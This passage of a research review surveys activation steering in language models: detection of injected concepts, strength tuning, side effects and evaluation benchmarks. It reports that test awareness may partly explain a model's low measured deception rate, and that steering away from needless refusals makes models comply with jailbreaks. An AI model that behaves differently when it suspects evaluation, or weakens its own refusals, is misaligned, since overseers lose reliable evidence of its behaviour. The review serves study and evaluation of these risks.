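How often a model reports an injection depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it read earlier text. The model reported these injections 0.3% of the time by default and 39.9% of the time after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the residual stream even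 when the model denied an injection, but these signs weakened in the final layers.

Training makes models far more reliable at detecting injected concepts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, named 71.2% of the concepts and raised no false alarms on unsteered prompts. But detection in Gemma depended on how the researchers computed the vector. Gemma detected at least about two-thirds of the vectors that closely resembled the difference-in-means vectors from training, but only 1% of those computed with principal component analysis. Detection training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on a mathematics test from 82.8% to 13.0%.

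Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. When steered, all five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested on factual questions gave the wrong answer more often after detection training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. One reason is that the original models often produced garbled text at high steering strengths, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Fine-tuning also weakened the safety training of Qwen 2.5 32B, which complied with more harmful requests even without steering.

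A model can sometimes recover without any such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while turning up an unrelated SAE feature. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began answering a question about probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, raising its score from 0 to 75, though the second answer still contained an odd reference to optics.

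Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of its responses, compared with under 1% for the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. These figures include only recoveries that the model announced. With only five models, McKenzie and colleagues cannot tell whether size, design or training caused the difference.

The model can correct itself this way just from reading the off-topic text in its own answer, without detecting the change in its activations. Steering makes the correction harder. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the opening of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7–13.5% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

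Staying on topic after the correction is harder to explain, because the steering continues. Another test scored only the text after the correction. Steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after a real correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may explain the rest, or the model may be counteracting the steering internally.

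McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 features linked to these corrections. Clamping them to zero reduced the share of responses with a restart by a quarter, while clamping similar features chosen at random did not reduce successful corrections. Telling the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed a digression raised the share with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

These results may provide little evidence about steering against test awareness. An answer about body positions is obviously off topic, but a model that has stopped suspecting a test may write nothing that looks wrong. McKenzie and colleagues leave safety-related steering for later work.

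### Will steering get harder?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* forecasts that steering with single vectors may fail soon enough that people who depend on it should already be planning for this. It argues that a model can recover from a weak push and becomes incoherent under a strong one, and that the range between them will shrink until no strength works. It also cites how quickly models' awareness of being tested developed. The first clear signs came with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. By February 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained Claude Opus 4.6's low rate of deception in its tests.

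The measurements so far only partly support the forecast. Larger models were harder to steer in the Gemma 3 experiment and in the comparison of two Olmo3 models. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues in which contrastive activation addition became less effective as models grew. But Radhakrishnan, Belkin and colleagues found newer and larger models easier to steer towards concepts such as moods and personas. The type of target may explain the difference, because a false fact conflicts with what a model has learned and a cheerful mood does not.

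The author likewise thinks false facts are probably unusually hard to steer towards, but still worries about the gap between small and large models. A commenter replied that steering methods could improve along with models. The author agreed that they might, but noted that safety would then depend on continually finding better methods.

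## Setting the strength of an intervention

A good steering vector has no visible effect when applied too weakly and ruins the text when applied too strongly. The right strength depends on the model, the layer and the token, and on whether the intervention adds a vector or clamps a feature.

### Strength relative to the activation

The effect of a given steering strength depends on the length (norm) of the activation it is applied to. Suppose a steering vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the activation. Adding it at strength 10 turns an activation of length 10 by 45°, but one of length 100 by less than 6°.

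Usable strengths therefore differ greatly between models. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered two open models at layer 16 with vectors of length 1, using the largest strength that kept the text fluent. For reducing toxicity, that strength was −35 in Gemma 2 2B and −4 in Llama 3.1 8B. Activations also tend to get longer with depth, because every layer adds to the residual stream. Their lengths can vary within a single layer too, and in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found much more of this variation in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen.

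One solution, which Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) use in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, is to make the strength a fraction $a$ of each activation's length:

$$h' = h + a\,\|h\|\,w, \qquad \|w\| = 1$$

A sweep of $a$ from 0 to 1 then covers a similar range of angles at any layer. Aparin and Gaintseva also test a method that sets the angle exactly. They choose the cosine similarity $\gamma$ that every activation should have with the steering vector, and calculate the strength each token needs to reach it. If an activation starts with a cosine similarity of $c$, that strength is

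$$\alpha = \|h\|\left(\gamma\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

When an activation starts at right angles to the vector, a $\gamma$ of 0.5 requires a strength of 0.58 times the activation's length, and a $\gamma$ of 0.7 requires 0.98 times that length.

Adding a vector usually makes the activation longer as well as turning it. Across seven models, Aparin and Gaintseva found that probes could read truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about equally well after they had scaled every activation to the same length, while the length alone revealed almost nothing. This might suggest restoring the original length after steering. But at a $\gamma$ of 0.7, doing so badly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. Making the activation 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the target. (Perplexity measures how badly a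 model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that keeping the activation's length fixed weakens everything else it represents too much. If the activation starts at right angles to the vector, turning it this far at a fixed length shrinks the part perpendicular to the vector to 71% of its original size. The extra 20% in length raises that to 86%.

### From no effect to broken text

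Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what happens as the strength increases. They study difference-in-means steering in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. In this model, steering changes the token's probability from $p(z)$ to

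$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Suppose that someone steers towards joy and the next word can be "fine", "glad" or "ecstatic", with $M$ values of 0, 1 and 2:

| Steering strength | "fine" | "glad" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 96.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 62.1% | 12.6% | 25.3% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 97.0% |

At a strength of 1, the joyful words are three times as likely as before, but still so rare that a reader would probably not notice a change. At 6, the model writes "ecstatic" almost every time. As the strength increases, "glad" becomes more likely and then less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, and that only those with the highest $M$ keep becoming more likely.

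They also calculate the cost. For small strengths, the model's average loss on its training text rises by

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(M(z)\mid x)\big]$$

where the variance is over the possible next tokens in context $x$. A weak push costs very little, but doubling the strength quadruples the cost. The loss can only rise because the unsteered model already fits its training data perfectly. This is an average over all text, so a particular task can still improve, as the translation of computer programs did in Radhakrishnan and Belkin's experiments.

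In a real transformer, an extremely strong steering vector outweighs the original activation. Later layers rescale activations before using them, so only the vector's direction remains and the model's prediction no longer depends on the prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their theory on eleven models, the share of responses that showed the concept mostly rose along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. The loss rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at the extremes. Sometimes the concept disappeared again at high strength because punctuation marks had become the most likely tokens.

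In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the damage occurs because a strong push moves activations out of the limited region that ordinary text produces, which is the region later layers have learned to process. To test this, they took pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. They measured preference, the log-odds of the first answer over the second, and utility, the log-odds that the model gives either of them. As the strength rose, preference increased steadily and then flattened, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides.

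Curves based on this explanation fit the measurements well, but that is only indirect evidence for it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model has no such region, yet it also predicts that the target effect levels off and that the loss is lowest at zero.

### Layers, tokens and clamping

The strength and the layer have to be tuned together. For Llama 3.1 8B, Xenos and colleagues fixed the layer in advance at 15, Eshraghi and colleagues at 16, and Aparin and Gaintseva at 24. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared several layers and found that steering in the middle or late ones favoured words that fit the concept better. Steering at many layers at once needs a smaller strength at each, because the additions accumulate.

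The choice of which tokens to steer also matters. Steering the prompt changes how the model processes the question, while steering only the reply does not, so a strength tuned for one may be wrong for the other.

Whether adding a vector or clamping a feature works better seems to depend on the case. Adding did better than clamping on Gemma models in AXBENCH, but clamping a feature for the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B produced more references to the tower than adding did, with no further loss of fluency.

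The strength can also depend on the prompt. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that steers less when an activation already points towards the desired behaviour. The method also steers less on prompts that are unlike the examples used to build the vector, and not at all on those least like them.

### Tuning on one set of prompts and reporting on another

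To choose a strength, a user can try perhaps ten values, from zero to the typical length of an activation, on a set of tuning prompts. At each value, they measure the target effect, the fluency of the text and the accuracy on an unrelated task, and plot all three against the strength. They rule out strengths at which the text repeats itself or ignores the prompt. From the rest, they pick the strength with the largest target effect that keeps fluency and accuracy above limits they set beforehand. Xenos and colleagues, for example, count a result on emotions or personality traits only if fluency and relevance to the prompt both score above 85%. Finally, the user runs the chosen strength once on new prompts and reports the result.

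The perplexity of the steered text according to the unsteered model is a common measure of fluency, but it is not enough on its own, because looping text is easy to predict and can score well. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore also count repeated three-word sequences. Length is another warning sign that is easy to check. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for steering towards compassion increased the average response length from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at high strengths.

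Reporting the score from the tuning prompts makes a method look better than it is. Suppose ten strengths all have a true success rate of 50%, and someone tests each on a separate set of 50 prompts. Chance gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. They would therefore report about 61%, whereas new prompts would give 50% on average. Testing all strengths on the same prompts reduces the problem, because easy prompts then raise every strength's score. But averaging over many concepts does not remove it if someone tunes the strength separately for each concept, because each score is biased upward.

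The more settings researchers tune, the more likely they are to get a good score by chance. Xenos and colleagues introduce a method that removes variation a concept shares with other concepts from its steering vector. It has two settings besides the strength. On AXBENCH with Llama, it scored 0.78 out of 2 when they tuned both settings for every concept and 0.61 when they fixed them. They chose settings by cross-validation, which tunes on part of the prompts and tests on the rest in turn, and then took a majority vote. Every prompt therefore influenced the final choice, so part of the difference may be due to chance. Eshraghi and colleagues separate the data more strictly, using 200 examples of each kind to build the vector, 100 others to choose the strength and 300 more for the final test.

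### Anthropic's social-bias study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, or on a test of medical questions. Outside this range, accuracy fell sharply. Surprisingly, the range was the same for all 29 features. Anthropic estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, so it may have missed small losses.

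Within this range, steering could greatly change the intended behaviour. Raising a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. Two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of the BBQ test. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the score for age bias by 17%, but the overall score by only about 3%.

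Other effects were harder to predict. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature specifically about immigration increased them by only 3.9. These strengths hardly affected general knowledge, so a researcher who tracked only fluency and accuracy in a sweep would have accepted them.

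Anthropic steered the user's question as well as the model's answer, and noted that this may have caused some of the unintended effects. In a small comparison, prompting and steering had side effects of similar size.

Later work on bias shows that a vector tuned on one test may not help much on another. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built eight steering vectors for biases such as age and race and tuned them on the BBQ bias test. The average improvement was 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second bias test and only 1% on a third. *DSO*, a paper from Apple, reports that existing steering methods perform poorly when the goal is equal outcomes for different groups, and trains the intervention with reinforcement learning instead.

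### The performance-gap study

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of using Goodfire's steering tool, Auto Steer, at its default strength. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and calculates a value for each feature.

Sprejer and colleagues used 14 requests, including being humorous, concise, empathetic and misleading. They applied each to 171 MMLU questions, three from every subject, and asked two Llama models to reason before answering. They compared Auto Steer with adding the request to the prompt, doing both, and doing neither. GPT-4o-mini graded how well each response showed the behaviour and how coherent it was, both on five-point scales:

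| Model | Measure | Neither | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B | Coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B | Coherence | 4.94 | 4.94 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

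Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting did, but with lower accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy was 46% with Auto Steer and 66% with prompting, and the larger model's was 73% and 87%. Compared with no intervention, Auto Steer reduced accuracy by about 18 percentage points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one.

The averages combine very different results for different requests. MMLU questions already bring out a professional or analytical style, so steering towards those styles could add little. In the smaller model, steering towards being concise or diplomatic left accuracy at 60.8%. Steering towards an educational style reduced it to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four answers, and steering towards humour reduced it to 32.2%. Prompting for the same behaviours did not cause such losses, so the behaviours themselves do not explain them.

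Some of the drop in accuracy may come from badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if its answer was not in the required format, which often happened when the text was incoherent. They argue that steering disrupts the model's reasoning as well as its wording, because more coherent responses were also more accurate. But the correlation was only about 0.3, and garbled text could lower both scores, so the correlation does not show whether the reasoning or the wording failed first.

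The study is good evidence against using Auto Steer at its default settings, but much weaker evidence about feature steering in general. Sprejer and colleagues expect similar tools to behave alike because Auto Steer follows a standard procedure, but they tested only one strength, one benchmark and one family of models. They acknowledge that weaker steering might have preserved more accuracy, and the default may have been far too strong for the smaller model. Testing a range of strengths, as Anthropic did, would have shown whether any of them produced the intended behaviour without the damage.

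Other results are mixed on whether steering reduces a model's general ability. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that turning up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, also lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. In *YaPO* (2026), however, several methods for adapting a model to different cultures left MMLU scores close to those of the unsteered model. Even Jørgensen and Hansen, who got better results from SAE features than AXBENCH had, describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production for that reason.

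### Steering only some tokens

Most methods steer every token, including those that already show the desired behaviour. Eshraghi and colleagues tested whether steering only a chosen fraction of tokens, which they call the budget, would do less harm. They built one vector from ten SAE features and kept its strength fixed, so the methods they compared differed only in which tokens they steered.

Their simpler method takes the dot product of each activation with the steering vector and steers the tokens that are furthest from the desired behaviour. The trajectory-aware method, called CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It expresses the reading for token $t$ in standard deviations from its average, $\hat s_t$, and subtracts it from a target of 0.75 to get an error $e_t$. It then updates a running average of the errors and calculates the probability of steering the token:

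$$e_t = 0.75 - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = 0.8\,\bar e_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2\,\bar e_t$$

The method clips $p_t$ to the range from 0 to 1, then steers the token with that probability. Eshraghi and colleagues choose $p_0$ on separate prompts so that the method steers the intended share of tokens.

Suppose that $p_0$ is −0.6 and the current error is 1. If the running average was zero before, it is now 0.2, and the probability of steering is 0.44. If the error has instead been 1 for a long time, the running average is also 1, and the probability is 0.60. CLABS is therefore more likely to steer when the text has drifted for a while than when one token is off, although the current token still matters most.

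When the budget was small, both methods changed the behaviour two to three times as much as steering random tokens or tokens about which the model was uncertain. With roughly half of the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the effect that steering every token had on emotions. The text was also better. Eshraghi and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B follow ordinary instructions while steering it away from toxicity or towards fear, and GPT-5-mini compared each answer with the unsteered one:

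| Tokens steered | Perplexity, less toxicity | Steered answer preferred | Perplexity, more fear | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | 23.0 | – |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 33.1 | 40.7% |
| Half, simpler method | 24.5 | 57.1% | 27.1 | 46.9% |
| Half, CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 25.4 | 44.6% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 48.6 | 38.4% |

CLABS gave the most fluent text, but its answers were no more popular than those of the simpler method. In a separate test, CLABS lowered the toxicity score by 0.24, compared with 0.21 without the running average and 0.12 with random tokens. Most of the benefit thus comes from using the current token, and the running average adds a little.

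A method that chooses which tokens to steer still needs a strength. All the methods used the same strength, so the experiments do not show whether a weaker push on every token would have worked as well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived that the damage from steering grows with the square of the strength, which is a reason to try a weaker push. Steering every token at half strength would do a quarter of the damage of steering every token at full strength, while steering a random half of the tokens at full strength would do half. But half strength might be too weak to have a visible effect.

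The method also relies on the steering vector to decide where to steer. If the vector measures the concept poorly, CLABS will pick the wrong tokens. If the vector also strengthens an unrelated concept, steering fewer tokens will make that side effect less frequent but won't remove it. Even with CLABS, steering towards fear made answers less helpful than those of the unsteered model. Eshraghi and colleagues tested only two fairly small models at one layer, on behaviours that a classifier can score automatically. Their proof that the feedback loop settles instead of oscillating assumes that each push has a linear effect on the next token's reading.

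## Measuring effects on other behaviours

Steering can change how a model behaves on other subjects without reducing its fluency or exam scores. For example, when Anthropic steered Claude with an anti-abortion feature, the model's answers also became more anti-immigration. Researchers find such changes only if they test for them, so their assessment of a steering vector depends heavily on which behaviours they measure.

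### What an evaluation should contain

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, propose three kinds of test to add to the usual test of the target behaviour. Their main example is needless refusal. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and someone might want to steer it out of this habit. A full evaluation would then include:

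| Tests | Question | Example for needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Does steering produce the intended change, including on prompts from a new source? | The model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| Closely related behaviours | Does the model still behave correctly in neighbouring cases? | It refuses harmful requests |
| Unrelated behaviours | Does it keep its fluency, knowledge and skills? | It does as well as before on general knowledge and mathematics |
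| Changed or hostile conditions | Do the related behaviours hold on prompts unlike those used to build the vector? | It refuses harmful requests that come with a jailbreak, text meant to get past its refusals |

Leakage is especially likely to affect behaviours closely related to the target. These are easy to leave out of an evaluation because someone has to identify them separately for each target, whereas a standard knowledge test works for any steering vector.

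Each test should compare the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) also recommend testing in contexts similar to the intended use and examining the model's output probabilities as well as its text. Probabilities matter because steering can make a bad answer more likely even when the model still doesn't give it.

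Side effects also depend on the steering strength. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with 15 measures. They tried a range of strengths for each method with an adjustable strength, and the strengths that produced more of the target concept generally also produced more side effects. When they switched from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones, the target effect often survived, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent, which someone measuring only the target effect would have missed.

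### Averages that hide opposite changes

Suppose that steering raises a model's score on one test by 10 points and lowers it on another by 10. The average change is zero, although the model has changed a good deal. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, avoid this by squaring each change before averaging. They call the result entanglement:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{d=1}^n \big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

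Here $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$, and the sum covers the $n$ datasets that test something other than the target. Squaring removes the sign of each change, so changes of +10 and −10 on two datasets give an entanglement of 10, and a gain in truthfulness raises the measure as much as an equal loss. Readers need the individual scores to find out whether the side effects were good or bad.

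*SteeringSafety* applies five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two of the methods remove a difference-in-means direction from the activations, and the others are contrastive activation addition, principal component analysis and linear artificial tomography. Siu and colleagues steered the models to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They measured the effects on 17 datasets, which cover these three behaviours as well as reasoning, honesty, moral and political judgement, and social behaviours such as flattering users or prolonging conversations.

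Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest side effects were on social behaviours and on moral and political judgement, where entanglement peaked at over 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. General tests of reasoning or knowledge, which researchers run most often, are therefore a poor way to detect the side effects of this kind of steering.

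Some effects went in opposite directions, so an average across models or a single score for bias could hide them. Steering against "intrinsic" hallucination, in which a model contradicts the text it has just read, moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. In one experiment on Qwen, reducing stereotyped guesses in multiple-choice questions made the model more likely to agree with openly toxic statements.

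The effects also depended on the steering method. In Llama, principal component analysis and contrastive activation addition both improved accuracy on factual questions by about 50% relative to the unsteered model, but principal component analysis reduced intrinsic hallucination while contrastive activation addition increased it.

To compare methods, Siu and colleagues divide the improvement in the target by the entanglement, which is how much other behaviours change. This ratio can be high even when a method does very little. A vector that improves the target by 1 point with an entanglement of 0.1 gets a ratio of 10, while one that improves it by 40 points with an entanglement of 5 gets 8. Linear artificial tomography had two of the best ratios for reducing bias, 7.05 in Gemma and 8.70 in Qwen, even though it had little effect on bias. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore also report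 the improvement and the entanglement separately.

Siu and colleagues also tested two ways to limit side effects. By default, they discarded directions that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which intervenes only on prompts that meet a learned condition, usually kept most of the target effect with less entanglement. It worked badly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition. Even with conditional steering, steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination made it more likely to answer harmful requests, much more openly biased and worse at moral judgements.

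### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

A vector may also have different effects on a model after fine-tuning. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, a difference that aggregate scores hid.

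An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model can complete a sentence with a stereotype, with something that contradicts the stereotype, or with something unrelated:

| Illustrative case | Stereotyped | Contradicts stereotype | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Steered, stereotypes suppressed | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Steered, unrelated answers suppressed | 45% | 45% | 10% |

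A score that counts only answers contradicting the stereotype rises from 30% to 45% in both steered cases, but in the second the model gives stereotyped answers as often as it did before steering.

Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more and a vector for one disturbs the others. Whatever the cause, results from a pretrained model are weak evidence about the chat model made from it.

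Developers can also write a steering vector into a model's weights and then train the model further. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* (2026) tested this on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using one intervention that suppressed refusals and one that shortened answers. The amount of steered behaviour that survived depended on the further training. Developers would therefore need to repeat the whole evaluation after each round of training.

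### Reducing needless refusals

Goyal and Daumé tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four add a vector: difference-in-means, a linear probe, a supervised steering vector and ReFT-r1. The training examples for these four included harmful requests with refusals, so that the vector would leave justified refusals unchanged. The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, computes one vector for needless refusals and another for justified ones. It subtracts part of their overlap from the first vector, then removes the resulting direction from the model's activations.

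On harmless requests from the same source as the training data, the models complied 4 to 32 percentage points more often. On ordinary harmful requests, their safety scores from a harmful-content classifier changed by −10 to +5 points. But when the harmful requests included jailbreaks, the safety score fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

The table below shows scores for partial orthogonalisation on Qwen 2.5 7B. The scores are from Goyal and Daumé, except those in the two rows marked as illustrative, which are invented for tests they did not run. The limits are also invented. All scores are out of 100 except perplexity.

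| Tests | Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Limit (illustrative) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Answers harmless requests, same source | 84 | 91 | Gain of 5 or more | Pass |
| Target | Answers harmless requests, new source | 52 | 87 | Gain of 5 or more | Pass |
| Related | Safety on harmful requests | 88 | 93 | Loss of 3 or less | Pass |
| Related | Corrects users' false claims (illustrative) | 70 | 69 | Loss of 3 or less | Pass |
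| Unrelated | General knowledge (MMLU) | 62 | 60 | Loss of 3 or less | Pass |
| Unrelated | Mathematics problems | 19 | 17 | Loss of 3 or less | Pass |
| Unrelated | Perplexity (lower is better) | 3.78 | 4.45 | 5 or less | Pass |
| Changed conditions | Safety on harmful requests in Chinese (illustrative) | 85 | 84 | Loss of 3 or less | Pass |
| Hostile conditions | Safety on harmful requests with jailbreaks | 60 | 48 | Loss of 3 or less | **Fail** |

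Without the last row, steering appears to make the model more helpful and slightly safer. Averaging all eight scores would also hide the failure in that row, because the mean rises by 3.6 points out of 100. How much the failure matters depends on who can use the model. A company that offers the model to the public should reject the intervention, but someone who runs it alone on their own documents might reasonably accept it.

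A simple threshold explains how a model can pass the ordinary safety test and fail the hostile one. Suppose that a model refuses whenever its reading along a refusal direction is above 5, and that steering lowers every reading by 2:

| Illustrative request | Reading before | Reading after | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but alarming | 5.5 | 3.5 | Refusal becomes an answer, as intended |
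| Openly harmful | 9 | 7 | Still refuses |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 6 | 4 | Refusal becomes an answer |

Models refuse openly harmful requests by a wide margin, so testing them on these requests does not reveal that the margin has shrunk. Goyal and Daumé's analysis of the activations is consistent with this. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than openly harmful ones did, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests also affected its responses to jailbreaks. This also explains why training examples of justified refusals gave so little protection. With difference-in-means in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, safety under attack fell by 28 points whether or not the training data included such examples.

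The weakness also appears when steering targets behaviours other than refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors built from harmless data to improve formatting, truthfulness or reasoning also made models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found a similar failure without an attack when they steered models to trust a supplied text over what they had learned in training. In the same Llama model, difference-in-means raised the share of answers that followed the text from 35% to 52%, and accuracy without any text barely changed, from 49% to 48%. But when the text was on a related topic and did not answer the question, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. Accuracy with such texts fell by 10 to 25 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

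Goyal and Daumé tested no SAE features and no model above 8 billion parameters. Their test of unrelated abilities was also fairly weak. Difference-in-means steering lowered the larger Llama's MMLU accuracy from 55% to 48%, but they did not count this as a significant loss. Because the test was too small to confirm a 7-point drop, it cannot show that steering preserved the model's knowledge.

### Published claims that rest on too few checks

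Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks. Eight tested for general damage, but each measured only fluency or only benchmark accuracy. Only one fully tested closely related behaviours, and another partly tested them. None tested whether those behaviours held under changed or hostile conditions.

The clearest case of an overconfident claim concerns partial orthogonalisation. The 2025 paper that introduced the method has "surgical" in its title. It checked that models still refused harmful requests, but it did not test jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found that the method lowered safety against jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points in all four models.

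Other claims have even less evidence. The papers that introduced contrastive activation addition and the removal of a refusal direction reported that models kept their general abilities, but this is little evidence about neighbouring behaviours. For side effects, AXBENCH checks only fluency and relevance to the instruction, so a high score is not evidence that a method is safe. Goyal and Daumé's review found no tests of side effects in three papers on trained interventions, including the one that introduced representation fine-tuning.

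Li and Kasneci's claim to have removed the harmful part of a steering vector has better support, because they tested types of attack absent from their training data. However, their evidence is about refusals and does not rule out changes in social behaviours like those in *SteeringSafety*.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) reported that steering often made models significantly worse, and that many papers either did not measure the loss or measured it in ways that understated it. It recommended testing steered models on small versions of popular benchmarks, measuring perplexity on high-quality text, and searching for cases where the method fails.

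### Does the target effect survive?

Changed conditions can also weaken the intended effect. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose one steering strength for each method on separate data and keep it fixed for every later test, as a company would probably do in practice. A method has to pass three tests:

- **Control:** The model must give the target answer an average probability of at least 0.70, which must be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 percentage points, and results must not vary too much between prompts.
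- **General ability:** Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks may fall by no more than 2 points.
- **Robustness:** The probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its normal value in the worst of several changed conditions. These include translation into Chinese, distracting or hostile instructions, and a vector built from less data.

Ding and colleagues ran the complete set of conditions on steering towards refusal. They tested two methods, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention (which takes its vector from a linear probe), on four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed the control test. Contrastive activation addition passed the general ability test on every model, while inference-time intervention always failed it, losing 5 to 11 points. Only one combination passed the robustness test.

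Robustness was much higher on average than in the worst case. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, inference-time intervention kept 98% of its target probability on average but only 65% in the worst condition. Some conditions raised the probability above its normal value, which offset the losses in the average.

The robustness test has a flaw of its own, which the results for contrastive activation addition make visible:

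| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, worst condition | Share kept | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | Fail |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | Fail |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | Fail |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | Pass |

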